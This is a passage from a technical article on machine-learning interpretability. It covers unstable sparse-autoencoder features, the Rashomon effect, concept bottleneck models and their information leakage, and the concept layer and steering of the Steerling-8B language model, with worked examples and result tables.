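Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the space of possible activations. Two surveyors can describe the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west, and any position in one set of notes can be converted exactly into the other. Similarly, the region may be a real property of the model while the individual features within it depend on the seed. An experiment with artificial data confirmed that this can happen,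 though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

This only partly reassures someone who wants to inspect the system, because a region that several features share is harder to label than a single feature. With more training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. But researchers can find out which features to trust by running the tool several times. This check also exposes meaningless results. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, even though an automatic scoring method still rated many of the features' descriptions highly.

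### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one murder (*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024). *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that models that perform about equally well can give contradictory explanations of loan decisions.

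Take two loan models:

- A: score = 2 × income
- B: score = income + savings

Suppose that every past applicant's savings equaled their income, in suitable units. The two models then give the same score in every past case. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 3 scores 6 on both. Under model A, all 6 points come from income, while under model B, 3 come from income and 3 from savings. If the applicant's savings rise to 5, the score stays at 6 under A but rises to 8 under B. The advice "save more" therefore helps the applicant only if the bank happened to train model B. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that, with real types of model too, people whom two models classify identically may need to do different things under each model to change the outcome.

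Both explanations in the example are faithful, since each correctly predicts what its own model will do, but it would be a mistake to treat either one as a fact about lending. Making the models readable doesn't remove the problem, because both are already simple sums that anyone can read. Madsen and colleagues respond by setting the list of concepts, the meaning of "removed" and the additive form before training. Explanations from two training runs then use the same vocabulary and can be compared, but the runs may still give a concept different weights.

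Some disagreements between explanations come from the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the model's random seed and the explanation method's seed separately. On two larger datasets, changing the explanation method's seed altered the explanations more than retraining the model did. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions for two models are not conclusive evidence that the models work differently inside.

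The Rashomon effect also supports the case for built-in designs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out that when many models are about equally accurate, a simple one is often among them, and developers can choose it. That evidence comes from particular datasets where many models performed about equally well, so it doesn't show that a readable model can match the best language models.

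### The case for post-hoc tools

Developers didn't build the powerful models that people already use to meet the five conditions, so post-hoc tools are the only way to look inside them. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers blocked a particular set of internal patterns in Claude, it still conversed normally but lost some of its more complex abilities. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the head of one research team argues for judging such work by measurable tasks on current models. On this view, a list of features can be useful even if it isn't the only correct list. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders.

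The Claude experiment also shows that the model uses the patterns the researchers found, not just that they are present, because the researchers intervened on them. Gao and colleagues grant that interventions make post-hoc explanations of particular parts of a model more faithful, but they object that many such small results are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

Interventions can also mislead. If a network has two routes to the same answer, blocking one may change nothing because the other still produces it. In the failing example above, the logit might have fallen by only 0.3 because the network also inferred flu from a prescription for cough medicine. The report's prediction would still be wrong, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the small drop that the network didn't use the symptoms.

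Redundancy also allows several explanations of one network to pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a behaviour. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Two such circuits need not contradict each other, but it is a mistake to call either one the only circuit for the behaviour.

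*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes stricter tests. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. In the paper's AI equivalent, a probe on the activations of a language model with random weights could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends also running every tool on a randomised network, reporting the uncertainty, and testing each explanation on interventions that were not used to find it. Passing such tests justifies some trust in a post-hoc report for those interventions, but the tests may need to be repeated for the next model.

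Building concepts into a model's wiring doesn't guarantee that their labels are accurate. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) supports designing concepts into language models and considers post-hoc methods the weakest guarantee that a concept is there. But it notes that putting concepts into a model doesn't settle what it means for the model to represent one. Researchers have mostly tested post-hoc tools for stability across seeds, and extending these tests to built-in designs is still an open problem. No shared benchmark compares the two approaches, so the instability of sparse autoencoders doesn't by itself show that built-in concepts are more stable.

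### What the conditions leave unanswered

Madsen and colleagues describe their standard as a guarantee for specified questions, so even a model that meets all five conditions is not transparent throughout. The three questions they specify are which parts of the input mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training texts the model represents as similar to it. The answer to the last question shows only similarity. Showing that those texts caused the output would require knowing what the model would have done without them.

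The allocator's report could pass every test in this section and still leave much of the system unexplained. It would correctly show that "fever and cough" added 1.1 to the flu logit, but not how the network recognised a fever and a cough in a nurse's hurried notes, or whether it would recognise them in another language. If the network had misread "no cough" as "cough", the report would repeat the mistake.

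## How can a network decide through named concepts?

The bed allocator's report relied on a variable for "fever and cough" inside the network. Engineers can deliberately train a network to have such a variable, which ordinary training doesn't create. They label each training example with the concepts an expert would use, train the network to predict those concepts, and have it compute its answer from the predicted concepts alone. This is called a concept bottleneck model because everything that affects the answer has to pass through a narrow layer of named concepts.

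Researchers built early versions for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks, and most later work starts from their design. It has two parts, an encoder g and a predictor f:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee X-ray, x is the image, ĉ is a list of numbers for signs such as bone spurs, and ŷ is a grade for the severity of arthritis. Engineers can convert almost any network to this form by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The model needs concept labels only during training.

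### Two losses and three ways to train

The concept loss measures how far the encoder's outputs are from the experts' labels, and the task loss measures how far the final answer is from the right one:

concept loss = Σ L(predicted concept, labelled concept)

task loss = Σ L(predicted answer, right answer)

The first sum runs over all concepts in all training examples, and the second runs over the examples. For the knees, L is the squared difference. If a radiologist scored the bone spurs 2 and the encoder outputs 1.5, that adds 0.25 to the concept loss.

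Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept loss while the predictor learns separately from the experts' own concept labels, and the engineers connect the two afterwards. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

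task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, nothing holds the units to their names and the model becomes an ordinary network. Joint training also lets errors in the final answer change the encoder, so a unit's meaning can drift away from its name if the drift improves the answer.

### Knees and birds

The knee data contained 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, with each point representing one knee at one visit. Radiologists had graded the arthritis and scored the 10 clinical signs used as concepts. Koh and colleagues reduced the arthritis grades to four levels, from 0 to 3. The bird data contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the concept labels for the birds were noisy, the researchers used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept values.

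The table gives errors on images the models had not trained on. The knee figures are root mean square errors (the square root of the average squared error), with the concepts measured in standard deviations. An ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from probes trained on its activations.

| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species wrong | Knee concept error | Bird concepts wrong |
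|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The knee task is a favourable case because radiologists use these same signs to decide the grade.

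Concepts can also keep a model from relying on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the encoder's training images showed it against many backgrounds. The researchers don't expect every list of concepts to help in this way.

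### Correcting one X-ray

A person who sees a wrong concept value can overwrite it, and the predictor then recomputes the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three concepts, that a predictor has learned

grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.3 × hardening

where narrowing is the loss of space between the bones and hardening is a change in the bone near the joint. For one X-ray the encoder outputs 0.2 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 1 for hardening, which makes a grade of 1.4. The radiologist can see that the joint space is clearly narrowed and scores it 2. When she replaces the 0.2, the grade rises to 2.3. If the right grade is 2, the error has halved from 0.6 to 0.3. She could also have worked out beforehand that the grade would rise by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so the concept is an inspection handle in the strong form.

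Her correction shows her how the model's prediction changes, not what would happen to the knee. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling, which may go along with arthritis without causing it. Raising the "swelling" value could raise the predicted grade, although making a healthy knee swell wouldn't cause arthritis.

Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of correcting concepts by having a program replace predicted values with the recorded ones, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting 2 of the 10 concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.16 for a predictor that receives all ten correct values. Most of the model's error therefore comes from predicting the concepts from the X-ray rather than from turning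 them into a grade. Corrections also improved the bird models, though a large improvement required several per photograph.

The training method also affected how much corrections helped. Independent models were slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all the concepts were corrected, because their predictors had learned from correct values. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the correct values, because its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after and its predictor had learned from those mismatched values.

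The corrections in these experiments came from the datasets' own labels, so the results show the gain from a perfect corrector. The bird results are particularly optimistic because the "correct" wing colour was the usual colour for the species, even if the bird in the photograph was an exception.

### Information that leaks through the names

The drifting knee model is another case of leakage, like the "sports" variable that also carried information about gender. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even without joint training. Their network used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was then always "no", so a predictor that used only their meaning would be right 50%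 of the time. The actual predictor was right 69% of the time, although the encoder had finished training before any training on odd versus even began.

The extra information was in the exact probabilities the encoder output. One digit might get 0.010 for "is a 4" while another gets 0.002. Both mean "no", but the difference depends on the digit's shape, and a predictor can learn to use it. In this experiment, the two concept outputs closely followed a single number that summarised each digit's overall shape. Using that number alone, it was possible to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

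Joint training adds a reward for leaking, because the concept units are also trained to help predict the final grade. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade knee X-rays using one concept each. A predictor given the correct value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Independently trained models had about the same errors, from 0.58 to 0.79. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. In effect, a unit labelled "bone spurs" was carrying information about the grade beyond the presence of bone spurs.

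Leakage makes concept scores harder to interpret and to correct. A radiologist who sees a bone spur score of 1.7 can't tell how much of that number reflects bone spurs. If she replaces it with the true score, she also deletes the hidden information that the predictor was using, and the predicted grade may become less accurate.

A unit can also predict the right concept from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs, in both independent and joint models. A likely reason is that all birds of a species had the same labels, so an encoder could recognise the species by any feature and output that species' usual leg colour. Such an encoder would score well on the test images but fail on a bird with unusual legs.

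The maps alone are weak evidence because they rely on gradients, which can miss inputs that matter. Margeloiu and colleagues accept that such methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. A better test would be to edit the colour of the legs in a photograph and see whether the network's prediction for the concept changes.

### Hard concepts

The obvious fix for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, so that 0.010 and 0.002 both become 0. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. With unrounded concepts, the model was highly accurate, which only leakage could explain. Rounding lowered its accuracy to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative concepts.

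But rounding discards uncertainty. The predictor receives the same input whether the probability of a bone spur is 51% or 99%. The 2022 paper recovers some of that uncertainty by running the encoder several times with random units switched off, rounding each result and passing the average to the predictor. If six out of ten runs give "yes", the predictor receives 0.6. Averaging the unrounded probabilities instead reintroduced some leakage.

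Concepts rounded to yes or no can still leak information if there are enough of them. Twenty such concepts can form about a million combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless random concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

Accuracy falls further when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models to identify birds using only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds, compared with 76% for the independent model that Koh and colleagues trained on the full list. More training cannot teach such a model to distinguish species that differ only in a feature missing from the list.

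### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept more room instead of less. The encoder computes two lists of numbers for every concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

Suppose for "black wings" c⁺ is (2, 1), c⁻ is (0, 3) and p is 0.1. The predictor receives (0.2, 2.8). If a birdwatcher sees that the wings are black and sets p to 1, the predictor receives (2, 1) instead. During training, the researchers made such corrections at random so that the predictor would learn to respond to them.

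The lists can hold details that the name leaves out, such as the exact sheen of the wing. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, these models match or beat ordinary networks in accuracy, even when concept labels are scarce. But a person sees only p, and the predictor uses lists that the encoder computes from the whole image. Two birds can therefore have the same p for every concept, including "black wings: 100%", and still get different answers that the report can't explain.

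### Side channels

Another repair keeps the named concepts simple and adds separate unnamed units, called a side channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that a bottleneck can be no more accurate than its concepts allow, and that a side channel removes that limit. The drawback, which Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020, is that if the unnamed units also respond to bone spurs, a radiologist who sets "bone spurs" to zero removes only part of the spurs' influence on the grade.

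One way to limit this is to switch the whole side channel off at random during training, as in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), so that the predictor learns to use the concepts where they suffice. A user can also switch the channel off later to get an answer from the concepts alone. Correcting a concept does not change the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and argues that some leakage is desirable. In most real datasets the concept list is incomplete, so an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

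I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where I(Y; X | C) is the amount that the input X reveals about the answer Y to someone who already knows the concepts C, and R is the unnamed part of the model's representation. In words, the unnamed part should contain everything relevant that the concepts leave out. The second condition, localisation, is that whatever a concept contributes to the answer should sit in the part that a correction overwrites.

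To encourage both, he also trains the network to reduce its task loss when every concept has its correct value. He hypothesizes that the simplest way for a network to do this is to take what it can from the corrected concepts and use the unnamed units for the rest. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did. It also responded to corrections, although the 2022 paper on embeddings had found that a poor response to them was a serious weakness of such hybrids.

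Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in random seed shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the independent model.

These results are good evidence that a model can have a large side channel and still accept corrections, but weaker evidence that its explanations are adequate. Five large weights can match while 500 small ones together decide the answer, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from unnamed information. The named concepts therefore leave out something decisive for perhaps a quarter of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a bottleneck without leakage would offer the same partial explanation and get more answers wrong. That is a strong reason to keep the side channel, but a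 user would still want to know which answers depend on it. Running the model with the channel on and off and flagging the answers that change would show this, and would take little compute.

### Grading by rubric and classifying by caption

Two designs from 2026 apply the idea to text. One of them, *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), grades students' written answers, using the dimensions of a marking rubric as its concepts. For short answers in computer science, it uses eight concepts, including factual correctness and use of terminology, each with three levels. The researchers train the encoder first and then freeze it, so the grades can't distort the rubric scores.

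Human markers disagree, so REC-CBM treats each rubric score as a noisy measurement and corrects it before computing the grade. In the simplest case it multiplies the score by

true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the true variance is 3 and the noise variance is 1, the score keeps 75% of its value. On the short answers, a version of REC-CBM built on the language model RoBERTa chose the right grade 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.5% for RoBERTa without a bottleneck.

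Zhao and colleagues then simulated teachers who edit the scores. On the short answers, inserting wrong values for up to four concepts reduced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.275, and random values reduced it to 0.375. Correct values raised it from 0.70 to 0.75. The large fall shows that the grade depends on the rubric scores, but the gain of five percentage points is the relevant measure of how much a teacher would improve the grades. That gain may be small partly because the simulation edited the model's highest-confidence scores, which probably had the fewest errors. The noise correction also weakens a teacher's edits, as it does the encoder's own scores.

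*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. A model that can describe images writes several captions for each picture, a program deletes any class names from them, and a text classifier chooses the class without seeing the picture. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, and a user can correct the model by editing a sentence.

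To test such edits, Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each of three datasets and added one phrase to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points for flowers, 13.0 for everyday objects and 13.8 for birds (from 41.7% to 55.5%). However, the program chose phrases typical of the correct class, whether or not the picture showed what they described. This gave the classifier a strong hint that a user could give only by already knowing the class.

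Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as free of leakage because the classifier receives only text. That rules out information hidden in decimals, but a classifier might still use habits of wording that no reader would count as a concept. The captions also lose visual detail. The model identified 76.9% of the birds, compared with 86.7% for the best image-based bottleneck in the comparison.

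### Correctors who make mistakes

Most of the corrections described so far came from an answer key. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) designed synthetic benchmarks to test less ideal conditions. Real datasets suit this poorly because few have concept labels, and nobody knows how accurate or complete those labels are. Of the 123 concept-bottleneck papers the researchers reviewed, 72 used the same bird photographs.

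In one benchmark, models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types according to their body parts. The researchers wrote the sorting rule, so they know which concepts matter and what their correct values are. They compared corrections from a perfect corrector, a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and a language model that looks at the picture. The table gives the accuracy of a standard bottleneck with the right list of concepts. Before any correction, it scored 84.5%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network.

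| Corrector | Up to 1 concept per robot | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, 80% accurate | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it corrected one concept per robot. Further corrections undid part of the gain, probably because they replaced values that the encoder had predicted correctly. With those corrections, the bottleneck and its expert did worse than the ordinary network alone.

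The language model was also right about 80% of the time, yet it made the results slightly worse. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept the encoder most often got wrong. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the benefits swapped too. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on whether it is right where the encoder is wrong.

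Automatic labelling caused a more serious problem. Concept labels are expensive, so developers often have another AI model write them. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a bottleneck on labels from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and it reached 71.9% accuracy. Correcting all its uncertain concepts with the true values lowered this to 53.6%, not much better than guessing. To find the cause, they rounded each of the model's own concept predictions to yes or no. This left its answer on every concept unchanged, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, because the model had been relying on leaked information in the decimals. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

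A corrector also cannot supply a concept that the list lacks. The training pictures included only six of the ten kinds of robot foot, and the researchers used those six as concepts. Forty per cent of the test robots had one of the other four kinds. With every concept corrected, the standard bottleneck correctly classified 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the robots with familiar feet. A probe could recover the missing foot shape from a concept embedding model, but the model's predictor, which had trained only on the familiar feet, made little use of it.

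A second benchmark measures how much human work a bottleneck can save. The model checks whether completed Sudoku grids are valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It decides a grid only when it is confident enough to keep its accuracy at 99%, and it refers the rest to a person. Under this rule, an ordinary network decided 2.6% of the grids, while a standard bottleneck decided 79.8%.

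A person can help with a referred grid by checking a few concepts instead of the whole grid. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the benefit as

work saved = share of grids decided − average share of concepts checked

The standard bottleneck saved 81.9% of the work with up to three checks per referred grid. Checking all 27 concepts let it decide more grids, but the extra checking reduced the saving to 74.5%. That second figure varied widely between training runs.

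Such a system depends heavily on the quality of its encoder, because a single wrong concept can make a valid grid look invalid. If each of the 27 concepts is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. Making the images blurrier lowered the accuracy of each concept by only a few percentage points, but the share of grids that the standard bottleneck could decide without help fell from 79.8% to 58.8%. The researchers expect the same pattern in document checking, where a form is valid only if every required part is in order.

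## Can a large language model be built around concepts?

Concept bottlenecks work best on narrow tasks, where a short list of concepts can cover most of what matters, such as 10 signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. A language model may have to continue a recipe, a proof or a tenancy agreement, and nobody can list in advance everything those texts depend on.

A language model restricted to named concepts can predict much worse than an ordinary one, even on very simple texts. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on short stories with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. One model had to predict each token using only 623 named concepts. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. The concepts probably captured what a story was about,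 but not its grammar or which character had just spoken.

Earlier designs dealt with this in different ways. Backpack language models (2023) give each token several learned "sense vectors" instead of using a list of named concepts, and people work out afterwards what each sense means. CB-LLM (2025) keeps a layer of named concepts and adds a side channel for everything else. As Gao and colleagues explain, it uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel, so that the channel doesn't duplicate the named concepts. CoCoMix (2025) trains a model to predict concepts as well as tokens. It takes the concepts from a model's activations instead of a human-written list, and it also lets other information bypass them.

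Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs published in 2026, has 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. It also has unnamed concepts and a leftover part, so it matters how much of its output the named concepts explain.

### Where the concepts came from

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they built one with an automated pipeline called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each typically about a paragraph long, and had a language model, Mistral Small 3.1, write 10 to 15 short tags for each. For a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game, the tags included "gaming", "how-to" and "streaks". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

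An algorithm then grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The researchers dropped about 17,000 clusters that Mistral rated as incoherent, had it write a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts. Science accounts for 38% of them, which reflects the content of the documents rather than a decision about what matters.

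Finally, the researchers trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and ran it over 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels are rougher than a radiologist's. Mistral rated them 2.94 on average, on a scale where 2 means a concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. The concepts derived directly from the original tags averaged 3.50.

Since a language model wrote the names, they might sound sensible without describing anything that people recognise. Madsen and colleagues tested this with lists of words that are unusually common in the chunks carrying a given concept. They ranked words by

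lift = share of words in chunks with the concept / share of words in all chunks

If "paperback" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about publishing and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20. Nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, with the names hidden, and tried to name each concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%.

For 34 of these concepts, eight people then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. These ratings are good evidence that the naming method works, although they cover a tiny share of the list. They also test each name against texts rather than against the variable the model later learns for it.

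### Splitting a prediction into concepts

In an ordinary language model, the last layer's activations at each position, called the hidden state, go straight to the output weights. Steerling-8B puts a concept layer in between, which splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

The known part is a sum over the named concepts. For each one, the layer computes an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the concept's direction, a learned list of numbers as long as h. The unknown part works the same way but uses 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position.

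A logit is the product of the hidden state and a token's weights, so it splits the same way:

logit(y) = known · w(y) + unknown · w(y) + residual · w(y)

Steerling-8B's lists have 4,096 numbers each, but this example uses lists of two. Suppose a sentence begins "On the ward, the patient called for the", h is (2.8, 1.7), and the weights for "nurse" are (1, 0.5).

| Part | Activation | Direction | Share of h | Contribution to the logit |
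|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.25 |
| Job titles | 0.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Unnamed concept 4,071 | 0.8 | (1, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.60 |
| Residual | | | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.30 |
| Total | | | (2.8, 1.7) | 3.65 |

If someone sets "hospital care" to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the logit falls by exactly 2.25, to 1.40.

The edit has to leave the other parts unchanged. The residual is h minus the known and unknown parts, so if the layer recalculated it after the edit, it would add the missing 2.25 back. Before an edit, the three parts always add up to h, and the output weights receive the same numbers as they would without a concept layer. This is true whatever the concepts mean, so only training can make the model rely on the named ones.

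### Training the concept layer

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it writes by filling in blanks. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in one by one, beginning with the token it can predict most confidently. It learned to do this from texts in which a random share of the tokens had been replaced by a blank marker. The training loss has four parts, all with equal weight:

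loss = language loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The language loss measures how badly the model fills in the blanks.

The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't indicate which token expresses the concept, so the activations k at the chunk's blank positions have to be combined first:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

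With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One confident position is enough.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts so that the unlabelled concepts don't repeat the labelled ones, but it only detects linear relationships.

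The language loss encourages leakage, as joint training of a bottleneck does. Madsen and colleagues limit this with a method similar to independent training. At first, the output weights always receive the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones. The share of labelled concepts falls to half during the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens, then to zero during a further run of 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when people use the model.

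Removing the labels too early made the words that each concept promoted fit its name less well. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, letting the labels' share fall to zero during the main run gave a fit of about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7, but left language ability unchanged. The gradual schedule reduces leakage but can't rule it out, because the language loss still shapes the activations after the labels are gone.

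### Inputs, concepts and similar training texts

Steerling-8B uses a different method for each of its developers' three questions about a chunk of output.

The system finds which input tokens mattered by comparing each one with a blank, using a method called integrated gradients. Blanks were common in training, so they are a reasonable stand-in for missing information. The method moves from the blank to the actual token in small steps and averages the gradient along the way, which makes it less likely than a single gradient to miss a token that matters. The model trained on blanks and actual tokens but not on the mixtures in between, so important scores are worth checking by blanking out the token.

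The system adds up each concept's contributions over the chunk. If "hospital care" contributes 2.25 to "nurse" and 1.5 to "doctor", its total for those two words is 3.75.

To find similar training texts, the system searches an index of the 11 billion labelled chunks, each stored as a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network converts the hidden states for a piece of output into the same format, and the search returns the nearest chunks. When Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 chunks already in the index, 96.8% of them appeared in the top ten results of their own search.

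That figure shows that the search works, but not that the chunks it returns influenced the output. Suppose the model states the dose of a drug and the nearest chunk is a leaflet about that drug. The model may have learned the dose from a different text, and might have given the same answer even if the leaflet had never been in its training data. Finding out would require retraining the model without the leaflet. The classic way to estimate the result without retraining requires a calculation that Madsen and colleagues consider intractable for a model of this size.

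### Turning a concept up or down

Steering means changing a model's output by changing its internal state instead of its instructions. To amplify a concept in Steerling-8B, the system adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Steerling-8B's weights already include a direction for each concept, while with other models researchers first have to estimate it from activations.

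The same push affects some concepts more than others, so the system adjusts the strength:

strength = target / largest logit increase per unit of strength

With a target of 6, a concept that can raise some token's logit by 2 per unit gets a strength of 3, and one that can raise it by only 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 12.

Suppression pushes in the opposite direction and also lowers the logits of words that the concept promotes. Subtracting the concept's entire contribution would also raise the logits of words that the concept lowers. In one example, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" this way promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". The system therefore subtracts only positive contributions. If the concept adds 2 to the logit for "paperback" and −1 to the logit for "breakpoints", suppression at strength 3 lowers "paperback" by 6 and leaves "breakpoints" unchanged.

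Editing the final sum has an exact, predictable effect, but amplification adds a direction that passes through the remaining layers, which may strengthen or weaken it. A user therefore has to test amplification to find out what it does.

Madsen and colleagues tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each, the model wrote 128 tokens, and Mistral gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality), which is low if either score is low.

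| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the further run | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering could not activate about a third of the concepts at any strength. The model had never been trained with an added direction, so the further run included short phases that added one and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing words typical of it. Steering improved, but only to about the level that a simple prompt had reached before the further run. Steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting does, but produces worse text.

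### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues track four measures of interpretability, all of which improved in their smaller models as training computation increased. The table gives the values for Steerling-8B, including a version trained further to follow instructions.

| Measure | Main run | Further run | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
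| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
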